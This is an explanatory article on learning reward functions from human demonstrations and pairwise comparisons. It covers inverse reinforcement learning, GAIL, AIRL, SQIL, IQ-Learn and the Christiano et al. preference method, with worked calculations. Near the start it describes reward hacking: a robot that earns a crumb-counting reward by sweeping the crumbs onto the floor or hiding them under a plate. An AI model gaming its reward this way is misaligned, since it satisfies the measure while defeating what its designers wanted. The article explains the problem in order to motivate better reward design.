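# Learning rewards from pairwise human preferences and from demonstrations in complex environments

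## What does it mean to learn a reward from people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal, the reward. Normally the task's designer writes the rule that produces the reward. Reward learning is for tasks where nobody can write a satisfactory rule, so the agent has to infer one from evidence people provide, such as recordings of someone doing the task or judgements about which of two attempts is better.

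### Reinforcement learning in one game

Pong, an Atari table-tennis game, illustrates the basic parts of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (the last few frames on the screen) and chooses an action (a movement of its paddle). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation, and in current systems this is usually a neural network. The game then gives a reward: +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 at every other step. The sequence of observations and actions in one run is a trajectory, and a short piece of it is a segment. The return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards, so a match that the agent wins 21 to 15 has a return of 6. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return. Most algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*,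 with γ slightly below 1, so that near rewards count more than distant ones.

The programmers of Pong wrote a reward into the game, but most tasks outside games come without one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward function would have to turn the robot's sensor readings into a number, and it is not clear how anyone would express "the table is clean" in camera pixels and joint angles. A designer could write a rough substitute, such as a point for every crumb that disappears from the camera image, but the robot could then earn the full reward by sweeping the crumbs onto the floor or putting a plate on top of them. As Christiano and colleagues describe, an agent trained on a simple hand-written reward often maximises that reward while behaving in ways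 the designer is unhappy with. This problem is commonly called reward hacking.

Even when a reward can be written as a formula, writing it often takes a series of judgement calls. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated walking robot whose reward combines a term for staying up, a term for moving forward and a penalty for control effort, and somebody had to choose the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) identifies this step as the difficulty in driving, since a driver wants several things at once and can hardly state the rate at which to trade one against another. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that deep reinforcement learning is also sensitive to how rare and how large the rewards are, so even a formula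 that states the goal correctly can be a bad one to train on.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of a person or another agent performing the task. A comparison is a person's judgement of which of two segments or trajectories is better. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and could answer that the left was better, the right was better, they were tied, or "can't tell". The contractors who judged Atari games first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions told them to pick the clip in which better things happen (shooting an enemy ship is better than being shot by one) and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. A program uses the answers to train a reward model, which is a neural network that predicts reward. Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption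 that a person is more likely to prefer the option with the higher predicted return when the gap between the two is larger.

A person giving a demonstration must be able to do the task with the agent's body and controls, while a person judging behaviour only has to recognise good behaviour when they see it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the difference between performing and judging. The difference matters most for machines unlike us, such as a robot with many joints and no resemblance to a human body. Swarm robotics is a more extreme case, and it motivated *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012). The designer wants a certain behaviour from the swarm as a whole, but doesn't know what reward each robot should get for its part. The designer can't demonstrate that part, but can still watch two attempts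 and rank them.

A demonstration gives the learner much more information than a single comparison, which indicates only which of two attempts was better. The demonstration contains an action for every step and, if the demonstrator is good, an example of success that the agent has never produced on its own.

People can also provide other signals. Yu and colleagues include goal states, and Zhang and colleagues cover live ratings of single actions and records of where a person looks on the screen.

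### What can be done with a demonstration

The simplest use of demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning, without a reward. Each recorded observation is an input, and the demonstrator's action is the correct output.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the same recordings and looks for a reward function that would explain them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the contrast as "how" against "why", since cloning reproduces how the expert acts, while IRL looks for the aim behind the actions. One can then use the learned reward to train a new policy under changed conditions, or possibly a policy better than the expert's. But the reward is ambiguous, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good,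 so it is consistent with any demonstration.

Adversarial imitation trains two networks against each other. The policy chooses the agent's actions, and the discriminator is a classifier that estimates whether a state (the agent's situation) and action came from the agent or the demonstrator. The agent earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. Training alternates between updating the discriminator on fresh behaviour from the agent and updating the policy on the discriminator's output. This continues until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, GAIL.

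Researchers disagree about whether GAIL counts as IRL. Fu and colleagues say it does not. When training succeeds completely, the agent behaves like the demonstrator, so the classifier can do no better than output 0.5 for every state and action, and a function with the same value everywhere is useless as a reward. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) grants that GAIL implicitly returns a reward function but also notes that this function ends up constant. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) presents adversarial imitation as an extension of IRL, *Swarm Behavior Cloning* (2024) says that it fits neatly into neither cloning nor IRL, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis place GAIL alongside cloning and treat IRL as a separate category.

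Whether GAIL counts as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) largely depends on how IRL is defined. Ho and Ermon describe GAIL as bypassing IRL and learning a policy directly. But they also prove that running IRL, then reinforcement learning on the resulting reward, amounts to finding a policy that visits states and takes actions in the same proportions as the expert. GAIL approximates this matching, so it counts as IRL if IRL is defined by the behaviour it produces. Fu and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a reward function that can be kept and reused. Their own algorithm gives the discriminator a special form so that a reward can be extracted from it after training. The stricter definition is more useful for reward learning, because a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every input cannot be used to train a second agent.

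### Test beds with a hidden score

Research in this area often uses two families of simulated tasks. The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari games in which the agent sees the screen. Christiano and colleagues used seven of them: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each input to their reward model was four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. MuJoCo is a physics simulator used for tasks in which a robot must hop, walk, swim, run, reach for a target or balance a pole. The agent typically reads positions and velocities instead of pixels. It sets the forces at the joints, so its actions are continuous, whereas an Atari player chooses from a few buttons.

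Testing reward learning on tasks that already have a reward lets researchers measure how well it works. When a robot learns a backflip, for which no score exists, researchers can only watch the video and judge whether it looks right. In Pong, they can withhold the score from the agent, train it on human judgements alone, and check the score at the end. This hidden score is the true reward. Researchers can also compare this agent with one that ran the same learning algorithm with access to the score, and the gap between the two shows how much performance was lost by having to infer the goal. Fu and colleagues did the equivalent for demonstrations by training an expert on the true reward, recording its behaviour, and giving the learner only the recordings. The demonstrators in such experiments are therefore programs, which are probably more consistent than a person would be.

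Atari games show the score on the screen, so Christiano and colleagues hid it from the agent with a black rectangle, and did the same to the speedometer in Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider. A less obvious leak is that many simulated tasks stop as soon as the robot falls over, which reveals to the agent that falling matters. The researchers removed these early endings and added a penalty to the true reward instead. They also dropped the standard penalty for large joint forces, because a person watching a clip cannot see the forces to judge them.

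*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* observes that if an agent trained on a learned reward gets a low final score, the score alone cannot show whether the reward was wrong or the agent failed to maximise it. Even a high score is evidence about the reward only in the test environment, and the same reward might encourage quite different behaviour in a slightly different one.

A known score also lets a program take the person's place by picking the clip with the higher total reward. If one Breakout clip contains two broken blocks and the other contains one, the program picks the clip with two, and if neither contains any it reports a tie. These answers, called synthetic labels, take almost no human effort, so researchers can repeat experiments more easily. Christiano and colleagues averaged three or five runs per task with synthetic labels but had only one run per task with human labels.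 Synthetic labels lack the errors and inconsistencies that arise when people misread clips, get bored or change their standards partway through. Results with synthetic labels therefore show how well an algorithm learns from perfect answers, but not how well it learns from people's answers.

### A short history

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and tested them on simple problems with finite or continuous states. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng used IRL to learn from an expert, assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights had to be found. Akrour and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues and others developed learning from preferences between 2011 and 2014. In APRIL, which dates from this period, the agent showed a new behaviour, the expert ranked it against the best one so far,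 and the program updated a linear score for trajectories. The test problems were a car that has to climb out of a valley and a simulated cancer treatment. Christiano and colleagues later characterised this line of work as relying on hand-coded features, in small discrete domains or continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. That is slightly unfair to APRIL, which describes getting its features by clustering the robot's own sensor and motor readings, but the score was linear and the problems were small. Deep networks removed the need for such features. GAIL appeared in 2016, followed in 2017 by the comparison experiments of Christiano and colleagues and the adversarial IRL of Fu and colleagues. Learning from preferences has since been applied to language models, and Yu and colleagues now list AI systems alongside people as a source of preference labels.

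### What "complex" means

Papers in this field often claim to handle complex environments, but they mean different things by "complex". One meaning is that the input is large. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as quoted in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), judged that IRL methods do not scale reasonably past a few dozen states or ten possible actions. This fits the older algorithms, many of which had to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjusted the reward. It fits adversarial methods poorly, since Ho and Ermon, and also Fu and colleagues, worked on high-dimensional physics tasks. Still, it gives a sense of how much larger the input is in Atari games, where there are far too many possible screen images to list.

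An environment can also be complex because it has a long horizon, meaning that actions have consequences over many steps. A Pong agent may lose a point because of a paddle movement many frames earlier, and an imitating agent's small errors can add up over a long run until it reaches a situation the demonstrator never met.

Exploration is a separate difficulty. In the racing game Enduro, the agent must overtake other cars, but an agent that steers at random rarely does. A reward for overtaking, whether hand-written or learned, does little for an agent that never overtakes. Comparisons of the agent's own clips have the same problem, because a person can only choose among behaviours the agent already shows, though a patient judge can still favour the clip in which it came closer to overtaking.

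A task can also be hard for a person to perform, which has little to do with the size of the input. Pong has a large input, but almost anyone can demonstrate it after five minutes of practice. Hopper, a one-legged robot simulated in MuJoCo, has a simple body and needs no pixels, but hardly anyone could take it through a backflip by setting the force at each joint by hand. As environments become more complex, good demonstrations can therefore become scarce while judging stays easy, or judges can see no behavior worth preferring while a good demonstration would still help. The question is whether demonstrations or comparisons still yield a usable reward in each of these cases.

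## How is a reward inferred from demonstrations?

One reason to infer a reward is that behavioural cloning, which needs no reward, is prone to compounding error. A cloned policy learns only from states that the demonstrator visited. When it makes a mistake, it can reach a state that appears in none of the recordings, where it is more likely to make another. In Enduro, for example, a good driver stays on the road, so the recordings don't show how to get back from the verge.

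*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra cost that a cloned policy's mistakes can cause. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The clone's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can affect. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 10, out of a maximum cost of 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be Tε, or 0.1.

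Some problems come close to this bound. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. In training it receives the correct previous output, but afterwards it uses its own, so an error carries over to every later output until another error cancels it. Their formula for this case gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same error rate and length, which is 47 times the linear figure.

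Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects data from the states the learner reaches, including those its mistakes lead to. The learner acts, the expert labels each visited state with the action the expert would have taken, and the program retrains the policy on all the data so far. The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. If one mistake ruins the run, u can be as large as T and DAgger loses its advantage. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training.

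### Later theory on compounding error

For tasks with discrete actions, the quadratic bound now looks too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. They bounded the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of the average error per step. Their bound is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations and does not depend on the length of the run. The expected loss of return is at most about this chance times the largest possible return. This limit grows linearly with T if every step carries a reward, but does not grow with T if the total reward is capped, as in a game that is either won or lost.

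The result requires that the network can represent the expert's policy, that it uses the same parameters at every time step, and that the expert is deterministic. If the expert acts randomly and every step has a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

Cloning is harder when actions are continuous, because a clone can match an expert's button press exactly but not its joint force. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. In their proof, the learner has too little data to tell which of two systems it is controlling. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but not the other, so a learner that imitates well on the recorded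 states will destabilise one of them. This is a worst-case result, but Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and found that the loss, relative to the maximum return, did not grow with the length of the run.

Changes to the policy or the data can keep error from growing exponentially. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two such changes in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In action chunking, the policy executes several actions before it observes the state again, which works if the system is stable without feedback. For systems without this stability, they add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include examples of the expert recovering. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, studied rounding continuous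 actions to a finite set. They found that the rounding error grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy is smooth in a suitable sense.

These results mostly assume that the expert acts as intended, which human demonstrators often don't. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η, and a learner that tries to match the expert's noise-free performance. With recordings alone, the number of demonstrations needed for a run of T steps grows by a factor of (1−η)^−(T+2), which is about 46,000 if one action in ten is noise and the run has 100 steps. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states the learner itself visits, the growth is only polynomial.

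Inferring a reward is another way to deal with unfamiliar states, because a policy can practise in them and the reward can score it without an expert present. The policy does have to practise for this to help. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that their negative result also covers inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) if the learner never interacts with the environment.

### The basic loop

The classic IRL algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, finds the best policy for it, compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward, and repeats. *Integrating kinematics and environment context into deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2018) applies this loop to off-road driving. The program compares how often the recorded drives visit each state with how often the current policy would visit it, and updates the reward based on the difference, so the update is zero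 when the two match. If the recorded drivers spend 90% of their time on a track and the current policy spends 60%, the update raises the reward for whatever distinguishes the track from the ground around it.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) note in *Guided Cost Learning* that most early algorithms solved a reinforcement learning problem on every pass and required perfect knowledge of the system's dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state. This knowledge is rarely available for a robot handling unfamiliar objects.

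### The maximum-entropy likelihood

The loop needs a precise measure of how well a reward explains the demonstrations. Early methods assumed that the demonstrator was optimal, so a single clumsy action could contradict the correct reward. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, instead assumes that the demonstrator usually does well and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

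The derivation, as *Task Transfer by Preference-Based Cost Learning* (2018) sets it out in terms of costs, starts from a probability p(τ) for every possible trajectory τ. Two constraints apply: the probabilities must sum to 1, and the expected return must equal the average return of the demonstrations. Many distributions satisfy both. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), which is the most spread-out distribution that the constraints allow. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero makes log p(τ) equal to a constant plus a multiple of the return R(τ). Absorbing the multiple into the scale of the reward gives

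p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)) over all possible trajectories τ′.

The partition function Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This form assumes that an action always has the same result. If results are partly random, each trajectory's probability also includes the probabilities of the random outcomes, which do not depend on the reward being learned.

For example, suppose only three trajectories are possible, with returns 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, so Z is 11.107 and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The best trajectory is the most likely, but the demonstrator picks a worse one about a third of the time. Each extra point of return makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.718 times as likely.

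Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. Their average log-likelihood is their average return minus log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated returns of all possible trajectories. The first term is larger when the reward scores the demonstrations highly, and subtracting log Z lowers the likelihood when the reward scores everything highly. If the possible trajectories have returns 2, 1 and 0 and the only demonstration is the first, the derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to the three returns are 1 − 0.665 = 0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. Adding these to the returns gives 2.335, 0.755 and −0.090, which raises the demonstration's probability from 0.665 to 0.77. A real reward model can't change each return separately, because one network scores every step of every trajectory, so raising one return also changes the returns of trajectories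 with similar states.

### Why Z is hard to compute

An Atari controller has up to 18 actions, so there are 18^100 (about 10^125) possible sequences of 100 actions. No computer could sum over that many sequences one at a time.

Z can sometimes be computed exactly despite the number of sequences, because many trajectories pass through the same states. Once a program has summed over everything that can follow a given state, it can reuse the result for every path that reaches it. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an exact calculation that uses this method, called dynamic programming. In a deterministic game with 1,000 states, 18 actions and 100 steps, it would take about 1.8 million additions, which is trivial for a computer. The method fails when there are too many states to list, as with Atari images, or when nobody knows which state follows which.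 *Guided Cost Learning* calls Z the main computational challenge of maximum-entropy IRL, and *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes it that way nine years later.

### Estimating Z from samples

Guided cost learning estimates Z from a manageable number of trajectories using importance sampling. The program draws trajectories from some distribution q, divides each exp(R(τ)) by the probability q(τ) of drawing that trajectory, and averages the results. The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every trajectory, but its reliability depends heavily on q. In the three-trajectory example, suppose q draws the best trajectory 1% of the time and splits the rest equally. The weighted values are then 739, 5.5 and 2.0. Ten draws have a 90% chance of missing the best trajectory, in which case the estimate lies between 2.0 and 5.5 instead of near 11.1.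 If q instead matches the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, every draw gives the correct value of 11.107.

The ideal sampler is therefore a policy that already does well under the current reward but keeps some randomness. Such a policy is also the end goal of learning, so one training process can both generate the samples and produce the final policy. The algorithm runs the current policy, adds the new trajectories to its samples, updates the reward, takes one step of policy improvement, and repeats. Guided cost learning thus updates the reward during the policy search, whereas older methods solved for the policy within each reward update. It needs no model of the dynamics, and Finn and colleagues used it to teach a real robot arm to place a dish gently in a rack.

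They found that with small batches they also had to add the demonstrations to the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise the reward model can raise the return of the demonstrations without limit, because the estimate of Z does not rise with it.

### GAIL and AIRL

Later in 2016, *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues) showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to a form of adversarial training. The discriminator estimates the probability that a whole trajectory τ is a demonstration. If the demonstrations have density p and the policy has density q, the optimal discriminator outputs p/(p + q). Substituting exp(R(τ))/Z for p, and fitting Z along with the reward R, turns training the discriminator into maximum-entropy IRL.

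GAIL instead trains an ordinary classifier on single steps from the demonstrations and from the agent. It doesn't need the normalizing constant Z, because a classifier only requires examples of both classes. The agent's reward is commonly −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrations. This reward is 2.30 when D is 0.9, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 0.11 when D is 0.1.

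Unlike cloning, GAIL can handle unfamiliar states. If the agent drifts onto the verge in Enduro, the discriminator soon learns that the demonstrator never goes there, and the low reward pushes the policy back towards the road. Because this correction depends on the agent's own behaviour, GAIL needs many runs in the environment, even if it needs few demonstrations.

Unlike GAIL, AIRL, the adversarial IRL algorithm of Fu and colleagues, ends with a usable reward, because it builds the policy into the discriminator's formula:

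D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

Here f is the network being trained, and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, which the program can look up. This is the discriminator from the 2016 equivalence, applied to single steps instead of whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues switched to single steps because the estimates for whole trajectories varied so much that the policy learned very poorly.

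The agent's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The agent earns the learned score f plus a bonus for actions it rarely takes, which keeps its policy from becoming too predictable. When training succeeds, the policy π matches the expert's and D settles at 0.5, as in GAIL, but f does not become constant. D equals 0.5 only if exp(f) equals π, so f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. If the expert turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, f ends at −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right.

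These values describe which action is better in a given state, but they mix the goal with the dynamics of the training environment. The full version of AIRL therefore splits f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The term g is meant to represent the reward, and h captures how promising each state is for later reward. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g at the optimum equals the true reward up to a constant.

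### Why adversarial training is unstable on pixels

These methods did well on simulated robots, but video games were much harder. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, adapted AIRL to images and found that the basic version never beat random play on Atari. An Atari game has about 75 times as many input numbers as MuJoCo's humanoid robot, which has 376.

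With so many inputs and few demonstrations, a discriminator can memorise the recordings. It might recognise a particular arrangement of background pixels instead of learning what good driving looks like. The agent then gets a low reward whatever it does, and so learns nothing from it. Tucker and colleagues tested the discriminator on new trajectories from the same expert and found that, after training on small batches, it misclassified far more than half of them. The standard AIRL code used only the agent's latest run of play, which was 1,024 steps in their setup. Adding several earlier runs sharply reduced the overfitting and improved the policy. In Enduro, compressing each image into a short code reduced overfitting even further, and the discriminator overfitted less with 1,024 compressed frames than with over 16,000 raw ones. The larger batches still mattered more for the agent's score,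 so overfitting was probably not the only problem.

Another cause is that the reward keeps changing. A reinforcement learning algorithm estimates how valuable each state is from the rewards it has received so far, so every update to the discriminator makes these estimates out of date. Tucker and colleagues rescaled the reward to a fixed mean and standard deviation after each update. This stops the reward from drifting up or down as a whole, but the ranking of states still changes, as it must in an adversarial method.

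Game rewards are also discontinuous. A robot's reward often varies smoothly with speed or distance, but in a game, a shot that hits earns points and one that misses by a pixel earns nothing. A network needs many examples to place such a sharp boundary correctly.

Demonstrations that solve the task in different ways create a related problem. If an obstacle lies ahead, an expert might swerve left in one recording and right in another. A reward model trained on both in similar states may give both actions similar rewards, and the resulting policy can switch back and forth between them and hit the obstacle. Adversarial training has an advantage over cloning here. Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that a cloned policy with limited capacity assigns probability to all the recorded behaviours and the space between them, while an adversarially trained policy tends to produce only a few realistic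 behaviours. But this only helps if the discriminator can represent the gap between left and right, which is harder to learn from pixels.

Tucker and colleagues tested their fixes on only two games, using programs as demonstrators. Their agents came close to the expert's performance in Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks, but remained far below it in Enduro.

### Methods without an adversary

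Fixing the reward in advance is one way to avoid the instability that a constantly changing reward may cause. Reddy, Dragan and Levine did this in 2019 with *SQIL* (soft Q imitation learning). SQIL gives every recorded step of the demonstrator a reward of 1 and every step of the agent a reward of 0, then trains the agent on an equal mixture of both with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. There is no discriminator to overfit or to keep in balance with the policy.

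The algorithm is soft Q-learning, which learns a value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, including a bonus for keeping the policy random. It chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). An agent on the roadside in Enduro receives no reward there, but if steering left leads back to states from the recordings, where it can get rewards of 1, steering left has a higher Q than staying put. The policy thus learns to recover from mistakes, which it would not learn from cloning.

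SQIL gives the agent a reward of 0 even when it behaves perfectly. As the agent improves, identical steps enter the data labelled both 0 and 1, and the average reward for expert behaviour falls. It falls no lower than about 0.5, because half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations, so expert behaviour still earns more than anything else. The labels contain no information about the goal, so SQIL produces a policy but no reusable reward.

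*IQ-Learn* (inverse soft-Q learning), which Garg and colleagues published in 2021, recovers a reward from demonstrations. Adversarial methods train a reward and a policy against each other, whereas IQ-Learn trains only Q and calculates both from it. The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions, and the policy takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The reward is Q minus the discounted value of the next state: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), averaged over possible next states s′. If Q is 2 for left and 1 for right, then V is 2.31 and the policy turns left 73% of the time. If turning left leads to a state with value 1.5 and γ is 0.99, the reward for turning left is 2 − 1.485, or about 0.52.

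Training raises the calculated reward on the demonstrated steps and lowers V at the starting states, while a penalty keeps the rewards from growing too large. This objective is closely related to the maximum-entropy likelihood. In a deterministic task without discounting, V at the start equals log Z, so in the three-trajectory example it would be log 11.107, or 2.41. Q-learning can estimate this value one step at a time, without listing trajectories or training a separate sampler. Because the reward formula includes the value of the next state, the recovered reward can still depend on the dynamics of the environment where the agent learned it.

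## How is a reward learned from pairwise comparisons?

Learning from comparisons avoids the sum over all possible trajectories that makes maximum-entropy IRL hard to compute. The usual model of a person's choice between two clips has the same form as the maximum-entropy likelihood, but its sum has only two terms, so a program can compute it exactly and fitting the reward becomes ordinary classification. Learning from comparisons is still difficult because answers are scarce, each one covers a whole clip, and the agent's behaviour keeps changing while people judge it.

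### Three processes running at once

Christiano and colleagues' algorithm trains a policy and a reward model together in three processes. In the first, the agent acts, the reward model scores every step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the predicted return. The second takes pairs of clips from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a person to compare. The third trains the reward model on the answers collected so far and returns it to the first.

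The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps playing while the person is deciding. The agent receives only the reward model's scores, not the person's answers. This makes the method practical, because the model scores all of the agent's experience and people judge less than 1% of it.

An Atari clip lasts 1.7 seconds, or 25 time steps, and a robot clip lasts 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps. The two clips usually start from different situations, because the program cannot set the game to any chosen state. If the person answers "can't tell", the program stores nothing. Otherwise, it stores both clips and a pair of weights, μ₁ and μ₂. The weights are (1, 0) if the person prefers the first clip, (0, 1) if they prefer the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

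### The Bradley-Terry probability and the loss

Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted returns of the two clips, each the sum of the reward model's outputs over the clip's steps. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the person prefers the first clip as

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), with P₂ = 1 − P₁.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between R₁ and R₂. The Elo system in chess similarly estimates a player's chance of winning from the difference between the two players' ratings. The sum has no discounting, which amounts to assuming that the person does not care when in the clip something happens.

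Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

−μ₁ log P₁ − μ₂ log P₂.

Suppose the predicted returns are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Then P₁ is 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718), or 0.731. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the probability to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708. If the person prefers the first clip, the loss is −log 0.708 = 0.345. If they prefer the second, it is −log 0.292 = 1.231. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.788, and it is lowest when the predicted returns are equal.

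The 10% allowance matters most when the two clips' predicted returns are far apart. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a wrong answer falls towards zero as this gap grows, but people press the wrong key at some constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. If the predicted returns are 10 and 0 and the person picks the second clip, the plain loss is 10, so one mistake could distort the reward model. With the allowance, the loss is 3.0 and cannot rise much further, and its gradient is close to zero, so the answer has almost no effect on the model.

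### How credit reaches single frames

The person judges whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. In the example with returns 2 and 1, if the person prefers the first clip, training on the plain loss pushes R₁ up and R₂ down, each with a gradient of size 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. If they prefer the second clip, the directions reverse and the size is 0.731, because the model gave that answer a lower probability. Since a return is a sum, every step in a clip receives the same push, so a single comparison doesn't show which moment made the clip better.

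Many comparisons together can reveal the reward. In a simplified Breakout example, each clip has two frames, and there are three kinds of frame: a block breaks, the paddle is on the left, or the paddle is on the right. All rewards start at 0, so each clip in a pair has a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and each frame's reward receives a push of 0.5.

| Comparison | Block breaks | Paddle left | Paddle right |
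|---|---|---|---|
| (block, left) preferred to (right, right) | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| (block, right) preferred to (left, left) | +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Total | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

After the first answer, the left-hand paddle position has as high a reward as breaking a block. After the second, the two paddle positions have equal rewards, and breaking a block has a higher one. A real reward model is a network that scores all frames with the same weights, so what it learns about one broken block also affects its scores for similar frames.

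The model can't fully separate two events that nearly always occur together. The ball approaches a block just before breaking it, so most clips that show the break also show the approach, and the model may assign some of the reward to the approach. This can help the agent by rewarding it earlier. Christiano and colleagues suggest this as a reason the learned reward sometimes trained robots slightly better than the true reward did.

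### Making the basic method work

A network with 28,224 inputs can easily memorise the answers to a few thousand comparisons. To limit this, Christiano and colleagues train three reward models, each on a random sample of the comparisons drawn with replacement, and average their outputs so that errors peculiar to one network partly cancel. For each network, they hold out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, as a validation set. They automatically adjust a penalty on large weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The penalty increases if the ratio is above this range, which indicates memorisation, and decreases if the ratio is below it, which suggests that the penalty is preventing the network from fitting the answers. On Atari, the networks also use dropout, which switches off random units during training.

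The comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward at every step raises both clips' returns equally, since the clips have the same length, so the probabilities don't change. The program therefore shifts the rewards to a mean of zero and rescales them to a fixed standard deviation, which is 1 for robots and 0.05 for Atari. The Atari value let the researchers keep the learning settings they used for the games' own rewards. They normalise each network separately before averaging, which also keeps a network with larger outputs from dominating the average.

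To choose which clips to show, the program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the three networks' predictions vary most. If the networks predict that the first clip will be preferred with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.107, and any answer would contradict at least one prediction. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45 have the same average but a variance of only 0.002. Christiano and colleagues call this method crude, and it made results worse on some tasks. Ideally, the program would estimate how much each answer would improve the agent, but this is much harder to calculate.

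The labelling rate falls over time. The reward model needs many comparisons early in training, because a policy trained on a bad reward may never recover. On Atari, the program collects 500 comparisons of random play and trains the reward model on them before the agent starts learning. Labelling has to continue because the agent later reaches situations that the early clips never showed, such as a second level. The Atari labelling rate after T frames is proportional to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000), so it falls to half its initial value after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 labels, which keeps old clips from outweighing new ones.

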